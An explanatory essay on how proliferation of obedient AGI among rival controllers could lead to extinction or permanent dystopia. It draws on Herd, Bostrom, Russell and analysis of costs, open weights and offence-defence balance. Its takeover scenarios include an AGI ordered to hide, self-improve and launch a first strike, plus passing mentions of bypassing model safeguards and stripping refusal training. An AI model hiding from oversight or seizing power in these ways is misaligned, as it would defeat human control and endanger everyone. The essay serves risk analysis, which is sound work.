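# How AI proliferation could lead to extinction or permanent dystopia

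## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

AI proliferation is growth in the number of people, companies, governments or other groups that each control a highly capable AI system. The worry is that even if engineers succeed in making these systems do what their owners want, humanity could still go extinct or end up in a permanent dystopia because some owners are hostile to others. Most writers on catastrophic risk from AI have worried instead about a system that escapes human control and pursues aims nobody gave it.

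### Obedient machines and their owners

An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans do. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. In the usual account, an AGI gives rise to a superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes a more capable AI, which then does the next round of research. The speed of this loop affects how much of an advantage a head start gives. If the loop runs slowly, a group that starts six months ahead of its rivals has a lead of roughly six months, but if it runs fast, the same head start could leave the rivals helpless.

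A controller is the person, company, government or group whose orders an AGI follows. A company that runs a million copies of one AGI is still a single controller, but someone who steals one of those copies becomes a second controller.

Researchers use "alignment" for the fit between what an AI does and what somebody wants, and it matters here whose wishes those are. An AI with intent alignment does what its controller wants, good or bad. An AI with value alignment acts on good values even when its controller orders otherwise. If ordered to design a lethal virus, an intent-aligned AGI would comply, while a value-aligned one would refuse.

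A hostile controller is willing to destroy or subjugate others to get what it wants. A cooperative controller would rather reach a peaceful settlement with others than rule them, but it might still attack out of fear of what a hostile controller is about to do.

### What counts as losing the future

Philosophers call the worst outcomes existential catastrophes. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the clearest case, but a definition limited to extinction would be too narrow. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that people who study these risks are at least as concerned about similarly bad outcomes that some people survive.

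*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts the catastrophes by what gets locked in, meaning what becomes practically impossible to change for a very long time. Humanity could lock in a world without humans (extinction) or a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse). The third possibility is an unrecoverable, or permanent, dystopia, where civilization survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

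A dystopia must be permanent to be a catastrophe on Ord's scale. Terrible regimes have been common in history, and they have ended because a neighbour invaded, the ruler died or the economy failed. A permanent dystopia would need a regime that none of these things could end.

Ord divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, according to an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively.

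- In an enforced dystopia some people want the arrangement and impose it on the others. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the familiar fictional case, and North Korea is arguably a stable local one.
- In an undesired dystopia nobody wants the arrangement, yet it lasts, because what is rational for each person is ruinous for all. The writer Scott Alexander's toy example is a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system, and nobody can afford to be the first to stop.
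- In a desired dystopia most people approve, and they are wrong about what they have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a dazzling economy of digital minds and AI agents in which, as it happens, nothing is conscious. On many theories of wellbeing such a world would contain nobody whose life could go well.

A world with many AGIs could lead to any of the three kinds of permanent dystopia. A victor who rules by force would produce the enforced kind. Rivals who arm and spy on one another forever because none dares to stop would produce the undesired kind. A well-meaning victor with a mistaken idea of the good might produce the desired kind without noticing.

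Whether a future counts as a dystopia also depends on the moral theory used to judge it. A classical utilitarian, who cares only about total happiness, might give that name to a future in which life stayed permanently as it is in today's richest countries, because there could have been so much more happiness, even though most people would call that future a success. Two forecasters who give different probabilities of "permanent dystopia" may therefore be disagreeing about ethics rather than about AI.

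### Russell's three outcomes and the idea of a singleton

The structure of the argument is older than AI. In his best-known forecast about the atomic bomb, the philosopher Bertrand Russell held that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, one of three things would come about before the end of the twentieth century: human life would end, perhaps along with all other life on the planet; the population would collapse and the survivors would return to barbarism; or a single government would rule the world and hold a monopoly of all the major weapons of war. He regarded world government as the only alternative to the other two (The Japan Times, 2016). The forecast appeared in *The Atlantic Monthly* in March 1951 as "The Future of Man" (Bertrand Russell Society, *Online Books and Articles*). It is also known as "The Future of Mankind", which UnHerd (2021) dates to 1950.

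Russell reasoned from the spread of a weapon among rivals. He thought that if matters drifted, the quarrel between Russia and the Western democracies would go on until Russia had a large store of atomic bombs, and then an atomic war would follow. He did not expect the next war to kill everyone, unless it came later than seemed likely. He was more afraid that the war would be indecisive, and that the surviving states would then throw themselves into weapons research and fight a worse one. None of his three outcomes had occurred by 2000, though the reasons are still disputed.

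The remedy Russell favoured in the first years after the war is as relevant as the forecast. Perkins (1994) distinguishes calling for an unconditional preventive war on the Soviet Union from making war depend on how the Soviets behaved. Russell's position was conditional, and he wanted the Soviets to agree to world government or to international control of atomic energy. While only one side had the bomb, that side could use the threat of it to stop the bomb from spreading. Writers on AI call the corresponding move a pivotal act, meaning a use of the first AGI that stops anyone else from building or using a dangerous one.

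Ord notes in *The precipice* that concern about existential risk was highly influential in the twentieth century, but people discussed it almost entirely in terms of nuclear war, so the discussion faded when the Cold War ended. It revived partly through the idea of a singleton, which generalizes what Russell had called world government. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own supremacy, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to oppose. Even a moral code could qualify, if enough people followed it and enforced it on the rest.

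Bostrom argues that a good singleton could solve problems that many independent powers cannot, above all arms races in weapons that could cause extinction. But he also warns that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". In a divided world, a ruinous state loses ground to its competitors. Its people emigrate, its neighbours may invade, discoveries made elsewhere reach it, and its reformers can copy more successful societies. A bad singleton faces none of these checks, and Bostrom thinks it might be stable for ever if surveillance and mind-control technologies let it suppress every internal challenge.

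He also thinks that life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. His main evidence is that political units have grown over history, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international institutions. This evidence is loose, and Bostrom notes that widespread cryptography could work against the trend by making centralized control harder.

Russell and Bostrom together describe a choice between many armed powers, which may destroy one another, and a single power, which may turn out to be a bad one.

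### Herd's argument, step by step

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd (2024) applied this kind of reasoning to obedient AI. Herd, who works on AI alignment, published the argument as a post on the forum LessWrong and asked readers to convince him he was wrong. He wrote that the scenario seemed "frighteningly likely", but did not claim it was inevitable.

Herd begins by claiming that the first AGIs will take orders. He argues that the people who run AGI projects like power and somewhat prefer their own values to everyone else's combined, so they have little interest in a machine that might overrule them. An AGI that follows instructions also looks easier to build than one with good values of its own, partly because its controller can correct it after a mistake. Herd adds that this technical argument need not be very strong, since the people in charge can use even a weak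 version as an excuse to do what they already want.

Herd next claims that nobody will find it easy to perform a pivotal act early on. In the more dramatic versions of the idea, the first AGI jumps so far ahead that it can build microscopic machines to destroy the chips every rival depends on. Herd expects a slower takeoff (the climb from AGI to superintelligence). An AGI only a little better than people would have to break into rival projects' computers to sabotage them, then run an elaborate monitoring system to catch new projects. The attempt could fail or escalate into nuclear war, and the people in charge might lack the nerve to try it. Herd thinks governments are more likely to have the nerve, but their attempts would also carry more risk of nuclear escalation.

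Herd argues that AGI will spread, that these AGIs will soon be capable of recursive self-improvement, and that someone will eventually order one to hide, improve itself and take over. He does not think better network security would solve this, because the attacker need not start with the network. It could set up robot factories that build more robot factories, underground or far from Earth if necessary, and use them to grow more intelligent and to develop weapons until it has one that works. It would then launch a first strike, an attack that disables rival controllers before they can act. Herd expects that whoever does this first will probably win. His argument requires that AGI make at least one important form of conflict offence-dominant, meaning that attacking is easier or takes fewer resources than defending. Several readers have denied that AGI would do this.

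He compares the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma that the players play only once. In the two-player version each side chooses between peace and attack. Write T for the payoff to a side that attacks a peaceful rival, R for each side's payoff when both keep the peace, P for each side's payoff when both attack, and S for the payoff to a side that keeps the peace and suffers an attack. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when

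T > R > P > S.

Attacking has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, because T is greater than R and P is greater than S. Yet both sides would do better with peace than with mutual attack, since R is greater than P. When people play the game repeatedly, each can punish an attack in the next round, which often keeps the peace, but a successful first strike leaves no next round. There are serious objections to the claim that real controllers would face these payoffs, but if they did, goodwill alone would not protect them.

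Herd stresses that the number of players keeps growing, and simple arithmetic shows why that would matter. Suppose each of n controllers has the same independent chance p of ordering an attack in any given year. The chance that nobody attacks in t years is then (1 − p)^(nt). If p is 1 per cent, the chance of twenty years without an attack is about 37 per cent with five controllers and about 0.004 per cent with fifty. The 1 per cent is only illustrative, and independence is a strong assumption, because a controller that fears retaliation becomes less likely to attack. Still, if the number of controllers keeps growing, each one's chance of attacking has to fall quickly for peace to last.

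The last step is disaster, and it depends on the controller's character. A controller who cares about bystanders will wait for a method that spares them, or for a treaty, while a vicious one can use whatever crude method is ready first. Herd's examples include drone and missile attacks on rival controllers and their data centres, faked messages that set off a nuclear exchange, diverted asteroids and even an exploding sun. He doesn't explain how the most exotic of these would work, and the argument doesn't need him to. An attack that gets out of hand could end in extinction, while a successful one may give the person least fit to rule a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose one's will on every rival. Bales shows how unusual that would be by noting that the United States lacked such an advantage even after the Cold War, since other nations and corporations could still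 check its power.

The step that says the first to attack wins is in tension with the step that says a pivotal act is too hard. If the first to attack wins, the first group with an AGI should be able to attack, win and prevent all later AGIs, which is a successful pivotal act. If a pivotal act is too hard, it is unclear why a later attacker would find victory any easier. The two steps are compatible only if attacking gets easier as AGI improves, so that the first group holds back while the act is still dangerous and a later, less scrupulous group attacks once its machines are more capable. The argument therefore depends on timing more than its short summary suggests.

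### What Herd changed

Herd revised the post after two days of discussion, and his main addition mostly resolves that tension. He now thought the danger so obvious that the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before AGIs capable of self-improvement spread, even at considerable risk. He had partly conceded this in the original, where he called it naive to expect governments to pass up world-changing power while they could take it.

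He also came to think that a few controllers, such as governments that each have a superintelligence, could survive together for a while. He thought they could not do so indefinitely unless their AIs found ways of coordinating that no human has yet thought of. The nearest precedent he could find was the nuclear standoff, which humanity has survived so far with only nine nuclear powers.

Herd hopes for a fairly gentle pivotal act. The first people to talk with a superhuman AGI would grasp the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium on further AGI development, and promise to share the benefits widely so that other governments went along. They would use their own AGI to enforce the moratorium, with as little force as possible. Then they would use it to solve value alignment and hand control to an AI that acts on good values in its own right, before somebody ruthless took over. A few controllers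 with similar values might do this jointly. Herd also considers universal surveillance by a loose coalition of AGIs and the people directing them, perhaps with encryption that protects privacy, though he does not know whether such encryption is possible.

These revisions shift the danger from an eventual attack by one of many controllers, as in the original post, to an early bid for something close to a singleton. More then depends on who makes the bid and what they do after winning. Russell's conditional threat against the Soviet Union was a bid of the same kind.

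### How this differs from the fear of disobedient AI

In the more familiar argument, an AI acquires goals its makers never intended, gains power in pursuit of them, and kills or disempowers humanity. Bales calls this the relatively well explored threat model. Its remedy is alignment, because the danger goes away if engineers learn to make AI do what people want. Herd assumes that they have already learned this. Better intent alignment therefore would not reduce the danger he describes, and might increase it, since more groups will want an AGI they can trust to obey. Value alignment would help only if hostile controllers could not get an obedient AGI instead, because an AGI that refuses to carry out a massacre is of little use to them.

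Bales explores a slower disaster in which AI does not rebel, but disinformation, cyberattacks, weapons and lost jobs make one another worse until civilization fails. He assumes that humans and their institutions stay in charge, that change comes slowly enough for people to follow, and that nobody becomes powerful enough to defy everyone else combined and get away with it. Herd keeps only the first assumption. In his scenario humans still give the orders, but AI could improve too quickly for them to follow, and a single actor could overpower everyone else.

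The separate dangers may well occur together, because a government that rushes to strike before its rivals has less time to check that its AGI is obedient. But the relevant probability for estimating the risk from proliferation is the chance of catastrophe given that AGI obeys.

### The premises to test

Accepting the conclusion means accepting very different kinds of claims, some about politics or technology and others about how people behave when they are afraid.

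1. More than a few groups come to control AGI, and nobody stops the spread early.
2. Attack beats defence in at least one form of conflict that AGI makes possible, and by enough to decide the outcome.
3. Some controller has good reason to strike first, or believes that it has, and neither the fear of retaliation nor the hope of a bargain holds it back.
4. The strike, or the war that it starts, can kill everyone. Killing a very large number of people is a different and much lower bar.
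5. Failing that, a victor or a permanent standoff can lock in a dystopia that no revolt, reform or decay ever ends.
6. Hostile controllers have an advantage over cooperative ones that is large enough to outweigh the allies and resources cooperative controllers can pool.
7. None of the proposed responses, among them a pivotal act, a treaty, shared surveillance and value alignment, prevents the outcome without bringing on a catastrophe of its own.
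8. The combined probability is high enough to matter. The fourth and fifth claims are alternatives, so either will do, but the argument needs the others together, and a run of individually likely claims can still be unlikely as a whole: five independent claims at 70 per cent each are all true only about 17 per cent of the time.

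## Estimating how many groups will control AGI

Herd's argument holds only if more than a few groups control AGI. These groups are hard to count, partly because using an AI system is different from controlling it. A customer who uses a model through its developer's website can give it instructions, but the developer can watch the conversation, block a request or close the account. Someone who has a copy of the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, can run it on their own machines without this supervision. For most purposes, then, the groups that control an AI are those that have its weights and any government that can tell them what to do.

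By that measure, few groups control the frontier, meaning the most capable current models. The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run such models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a preprint on national AI capability. Roughly a dozen companies in those two countries train models at or near the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen.

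### How fast the cost falls

A group with enough money can train its own model, and the sum it needs for any given capability keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace the fall to two causes. Better hardware buys more compute (calculations) per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance out of the same compute. If a developer spends i dollars on training, the performance p of the resulting model is

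p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h gives the compute that the money buys and f_a gives the performance that the compute yields. Both functions improve over time, so p rises for a fixed i, and the i that a fixed p requires goes down.

Between 2006 and 2021, the compute per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to train a model to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy halved every nine months as algorithms improved. Together, these trends make training about 3.6 times cheaper each year. Actual prices fell about that fast, from over $1,000 to train such a classifier in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The evidence for language models is thinner. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a little over a threefold drop per year.

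These figures are old, and nobody knows whether they would hold for an AGI, but they give a sense of scale. If the cost falls by a factor of g each year, it falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln g years. Suppose the first company to train an AGI spends $1 billion doing so.

| Training cost | If efficiency improves 3 times a year | If it improves 6 times a year | Who could plausibly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | at the start | at the start | the largest technology companies and the richest governments |
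| $100 million | after 2.1 years | after 1.3 years | well-funded start-ups, many large companies, most middle-sized states |
| $10 million | after 4.2 years | after 2.6 years | universities, rich individuals, the larger criminal organizations |

A newcomer would pay more than this, because the final training run is only part of the cost. AI companies use most of the compute they buy for experiments, and a group that lacks the leaders' know-how has to run many of its own.

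Running a model has become cheaper too. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, compared the prices of models with similar hacking skills. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The drop was much smaller between Claude Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2, at $6.12 four months later. AISI used advertised prices, so the actual computing costs may differ. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

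### Copying the leaders

Groups that cannot afford the leaders' research can copy its results. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI's Anson Ho considers whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho doubts that poorer companies can make up the difference by inventing better algorithms, because testing them takes compute and the richest companies can outbid everyone else for researchers.

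Followers benefit more from other people's inventions. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, though DeepMind had published limited information about it. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, several companies released their own within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's version took about a tenth of the compute that o1 did, although the figure for o1 is speculative. Even when a leader publishes nothing, rivals learn from its success that the goal is achievable, and employees who change jobs take knowledge with them. Leaders have become more secretive in response. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the architecture and data behind GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

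A follower can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is loosely called distillation. This takes surprisingly little data. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 with around 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Ho tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, which narrows a tenfold gap but doesn't close it. Performance falls sharply if the distilled model is too small. On a hard mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. A leader can also withhold its best model from the public so that followers can't train on its answers. American companies want Washington to regulate distillation, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears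 China's open-source AI* (2026).

Copying methods and answers still leaves a follower months behind, because it has to train its own model. Stealing the weights gives it the frontier model itself, without the delay of training or the expense of research, though it still needs chips to run the model. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups among those who might try. Theft is the hardest of these routes to forecast, because victims don't notice a careful thief, but AI is probably making attempts cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the cost of each additional sophisticated break-in is falling fast, and Anthropic has reported that a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

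### Open weights

Some developers give away their models' weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware become a controller. The developer can never take the model back, and can no longer monitor users or ban them. Users can often undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests. Such models are already popular. In July 2026, the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers rent access to hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight, as Axios reported in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenRouter is a skewed sample, though, because most people who use a closed model such as Claude get it elsewhere.

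Open models are not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI put their average lag at four months between January and May 2026, using an index that combines many tests. AISI tested only hacking. In July, it found that recent open models matched closed ones from four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for the open models it tested in 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag in hacking at six to seven months. The two organizations use different tests, so the October figure does not mean that the gap has widened since July.

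The real lag may be longer, because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that compares public tests with private ones, concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest, which would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. Some of the difference may come from outside companies serving the open models badly. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* describes how the gap also moves in cycles: one company finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then the others work out how it was done and catch up.

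A cycle of this kind seems to have begun in April 2026, when two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. Three months later the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model to date. AISI and its American counterpart tested it on 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs code inside Google's Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, the most serious result possible, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41. K3 did better at a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven of ten for the best closed models.

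### Thresholds and leads

K3 was therefore well behind the leading models, but it could do something that only closed models could do a few months earlier. Pilz and colleagues call the two sides of this the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more groups can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the leading groups also advance. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) introduced both ideas, but applied them to the data needed for training rather than the money.

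Suppose a large company, a smaller company and a private individual each have a fixed budget, and none of their models has a certain dangerous skill yet. As training becomes more efficient, the large company's models gain the skill first, then the smaller company's, and eventually the individual's. By then, the large company has models that neither of the others can match. In reality, the leaders' budgets are growing too. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier model rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If efficiency triples in a year, a developer with a constant budget can do the equivalent of three times as much training, while a leader that also triples its spending can do nine times as much.

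The access effect matters most when AI becomes dangerous at an absolute level of capability. If a certain level of skill is enough to design a pandemic virus, every controller whose AI reaches that level is a danger, however far ahead the leaders are. Better models protect people only if someone can use them for defence, and Pilz and colleagues doubt that this will always be possible. They point out that even a very good protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a slightly worse one.

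When the danger is conquest, strength relative to rivals matters more, and the performance effect keeps the weaker controllers weak. Thousands of people with last year's AGI might pose little threat to the government that has this year's. Even a small lead can matter a great deal in a contest that only one side can win. In high-speed trading, for example, a marginally faster program takes the profit. Forecasters should therefore count everyone above the threshold when they estimate the risk of engineered pandemics, but mainly the groups near the front when they estimate the risk of a global takeover.

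The two counts would converge if AI reached a level beyond which better performance had no practical benefit. The leaders would stop pulling ahead, the cost of matching them would keep falling, and many groups would end up with about equally good systems.

### Whether one project could pull away

The leader could instead get so far ahead that the followers stop mattering. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines how recursive self-improvement could cause this through better software alone. The outcome depends on a quantity r, which compares the growth of the automated research workforce with the growing difficulty of finding new improvements. Progress fades if r is below 1, continues at a steady pace if r is 1, and accelerates if r is above 1.

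Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times faster within about a year and a half. A four-month lag would then equal about forty months of progress at today's pace.

However, several obstacles could slow or prevent this. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and if those tests must grow as frontier models do, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Training runs can take three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues think existing productivity gains are too small to start an explosion, though they believe newer systems are getting close. By Anthropic's own measurements, the share of its research that AI completed with only high-level human supervision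 rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

Even an explosive lead would not by itself leave one superintelligence in the world, because the followers would keep improving unless someone stopped them. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have built a simple model of this. Let A be the time the leader needs to prepare a disabling attack, D the time the follower needs to prepare a defence, and L the follower's lag. If the leader always attacks, it ends up alone whenever

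A < L + D.

They had in mind AIs with goals of their own, but the timing works the same way for obedient AIs with human controllers. In one of their examples, the lag is probably months while attack and defence take days, and the chance of a single survivor is at least 92 per cent. In another, the average lag is 15 units of time, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3. This gives the defender plenty of time, so the chance of a single survivor is only about 0.3 per cent.

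The speed of takeoff drops out of the inequality because it is the same for both sides in the model. A faster takeoff can still affect the result by shortening A, because a more advanced AI could probably prepare an attack more quickly.

The right value for L is the lag of the closest serious rival, which is much shorter than the lag of open models. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released models within two weeks that all scored between 155 and 157 on Epoch AI's index, a difference smaller than the margin of error. If the race to AGI is this close, a leader would need to prepare its attack in weeks or have some way to overcome a defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that having several rivals makes this harder, since the leader must beat all of them and can be less sure that it is ahead. The main uncertainty is that companies choose what to release and when, so one that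 automated its research in secret could be further ahead than anyone outside knew.

### Scarce compute and government control

The need for compute could also keep the number of serious contenders small. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single frontier developer's compute could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers once AI is that capable, assuming it costs about as much to run as it does today. Someone who downloaded or stole the same AGI but had only a few chips could run far fewer. That might be enough to design a weapon, but it would not help much in a contest of industrial strength.

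Governments can also restrict access, as the United States did abruptly in June 2026, in a case that Woodward and Rogoyski describe in detail. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to supply its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. The department reportedly acted because of a way round the models' safeguards that exposed their hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't identify foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June, the department let Anthropic supply the more specialized model to certain trusted partners and its own foreign employees without a licence. Foreign users regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

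The directive cut off users of these models but did not reduce the number of groups controlling them, because Anthropic had never published the weights. It did show that the US government can give orders to the companies that hold the weights. An executive order the same month created a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release, and other leading developers have reportedly accepted its right to approve customers for their most advanced systems. If this continues, it may make more sense to count governments than companies.

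Open models have largely escaped these rules. A voluntary White House framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but so far reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. An American rule also could not recall copies already downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to the 1990s, when the US government tried to restrict the export of strong encryption but failed because the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software.

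Restrictions can create new contenders. The United States once degraded the civilian GPS signal and kept the power to cut it off in a crisis. Europe and China built their own systems, and Russia revived an old one. After the June directive, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. But Woodward and Rogoyski think almost no state can keep pace with the leaders in training. Chinese open-weight models are the likelier substitute, and they are available only for as long as Beijing allows its companies to release them.

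In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect a light-touch policy to lead by default to the open release of highly capable models. They don't think this policy can last, because they expect governments to step in as AI becomes important to their armed forces. A US national project to dominate AI would limit the spread of these models, but they think it would also bring an arms race. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier development and regards either course as unacceptably dangerous.

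### A rough count

If the present race continues, somewhere between two and a dozen groups will probably control AGI within a few months of its first appearance. The number would be near two if the US and Chinese governments had taken control of their countries' AI companies by then, and near a dozen if they had not. After those first months, the number depends mostly on the pace of progress. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at recent rates or accelerate dramatically.

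A plateau soon after AGI would spread control most evenly, since nearly everyone could catch up. If progress accelerated dramatically, one project might gain sole control, but only if it acted before its rivals, which may be just weeks behind. If recent rates continue, an open-weight AGI would follow the first closed one in roughly four months to a year. Anyone who could afford the hardware would then have an AGI, while a handful of companies or governments would have something better. This middle case currently has the most evidence, and it would satisfy the first premise of Herd's argument with respect to absolute thresholds.

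This assumes that developers will keep publishing their best weights. By April 2026, Alibaba seemed to be moving towards closed releases, and Meta had gone back and forth on whether to publish its weights. If open releases stopped, outsiders would have to steal the weights or wait for training to get cheaper. If training costs fell threefold each year, a $1 billion AGI would come within reach of a $10 million budget in about four years.

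## Testing whether attack beats defence

If a few groups have AI near the frontier and many more have AI above some dangerous threshold, everyone's safety depends on how much harm any one of them could do to the rest. Herd thinks attackers have the easier job because, as he writes in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, explosions are harder to stop than to set off. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied arms races, gave the classic definition of offence having the advantage, which is that destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. Jervis had armies in mind, so for hackers, pathogens and drones it is simpler to compare what attack and defence cost.

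Defence here means making an attack fail, whereas deterrence leaves the attack possible but makes the attacker suffer for it. No country can reliably stop a large nuclear missile attack, so offence dominates nuclear war. Yet no nuclear power has launched such an attack on another, because the victim could retaliate with its own nuclear weapons.

### Three tests for a weapon

Herd notes that Eli Tyre and Steve Byrnes, who also write about AI risk, reached similar conclusions through different arguments. One of these arguments starts with the weapons that AGI might invent and applies three tests to each form of conflict.

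Suppose engineers learn to build microscopic weapons. If microscopic defences can reliably destroy them at the same cost or less, a threatened group can protect itself without attacking first.

*Does a small edge in intelligence beat a large edge in resources?* Suppose two AIs each command a fleet of drones, and the smarter AI's drones destroy enemies 1.5 times as fast. In a standard model of combat, which the engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War, a fleet's strength is the rate at which each drone destroys enemies multiplied by the square of the number of drones. The other AI can therefore match it with √1.5 times as many drones, or about 22 per cent more. Resources matter a lot in a battle like this, but they may matter very little in hacking. If only the smarter AI can see a flaw in the software that all its rival's computers run, adding more computers won't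 protect the rival, because the smarter AI can break into those too.

*Can someone make the weapon cheaply or quietly?* Nuclear weapons need scarce uranium and a large, conspicuous industry, which is largely why only nine countries have them. If anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with household materials, no treaty could have kept the number so low.

Call a weapon O if attack beats defence, I if intelligence beats resources, C if it is cheap and Q if someone can develop it quietly. Preventing the weapon's development is the only remedy when

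(O or I) and (C or Q).

Nuclear weapons meet the first half of the condition, since attack beats defence, but they aren't cheap, so countries can limit their spread by agreement. A cheap weapon that defenders can beat meets only the second half, provided that cleverness doesn't decide the contest either. When a weapon meets both halves, somebody has to stop it before it exists. AGI would be the inventor, so that probably means stopping other people's AGIs, which is the case for a pivotal act.

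If no possible weapon met the condition, there would be much less need for a pivotal act. A large number of AIs could jointly punish any AI that attacked, and each would have good reason to side with the enforcers because it could not expect to beat them. This would work only if the most capable AI were not far ahead of the next and the AIs did not conspire.

An attacker can choose where to fight. If defence has the advantage on nine fronts and attack has it on the tenth, a sensible attacker will fight on the tenth, so the conflict as a whole favours attack. Similarly, an intelligent AI with few resources can look for a contest that rewards intelligence, such as trading shares, and use the profits to buy what it lacks.

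New technology also changes the fronts. Cannon dominated naval warfare until shipbuilders armoured ships' hulls, and German submarines sank many merchant ships until the ships began to sail in convoys. Each generation of AI could open fronts that nobody has thought to defend. If a new generation arrives every few months, a balance that favours defence may not last long.

### The single domain theorem

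otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a post on LessWrong that they wrote partly with AI, turn the point about the weakest front into what they call the single domain theorem. If attackers can win in just one domain, and winning there is enough to take over, then the whole defence fails. This is closer to a definition than a theorem, because the words "enough to take over" do most of the work. It is still useful as a warning about the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which several imperfect defences add up to a good one because the holes in one layer rarely line up with the holes in the next. Layers help only on the front that they cover.

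Suppose there are eight fronts, and defenders have a 90 per cent chance of holding each one. If the fronts are independent and the loss of any of them is fatal, the chance of surviving is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

Defenders who are good at defending every front would still probably lose, because they have to hold all eight. To have a 90 per cent chance of doing so, they would need a 98.7 per cent chance on each. But this result depends heavily on its assumptions.

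| Assumption about the eight fronts | Chance that the defence survives |
|---|---|
| Independent, and losing one is fatal | 43% |
| Half of each front's risk comes from a shared cause that opens all eight at once | 62% |
| All eight hold or all eight fall | 90% |
| Independent, but only losing two or more is fatal | 81% |
| Independent, but only losing three or more is fatal | 96% |
| The attacker tries one front at a time, and each failure gives defenders an even chance of stopping it for good | 82% |

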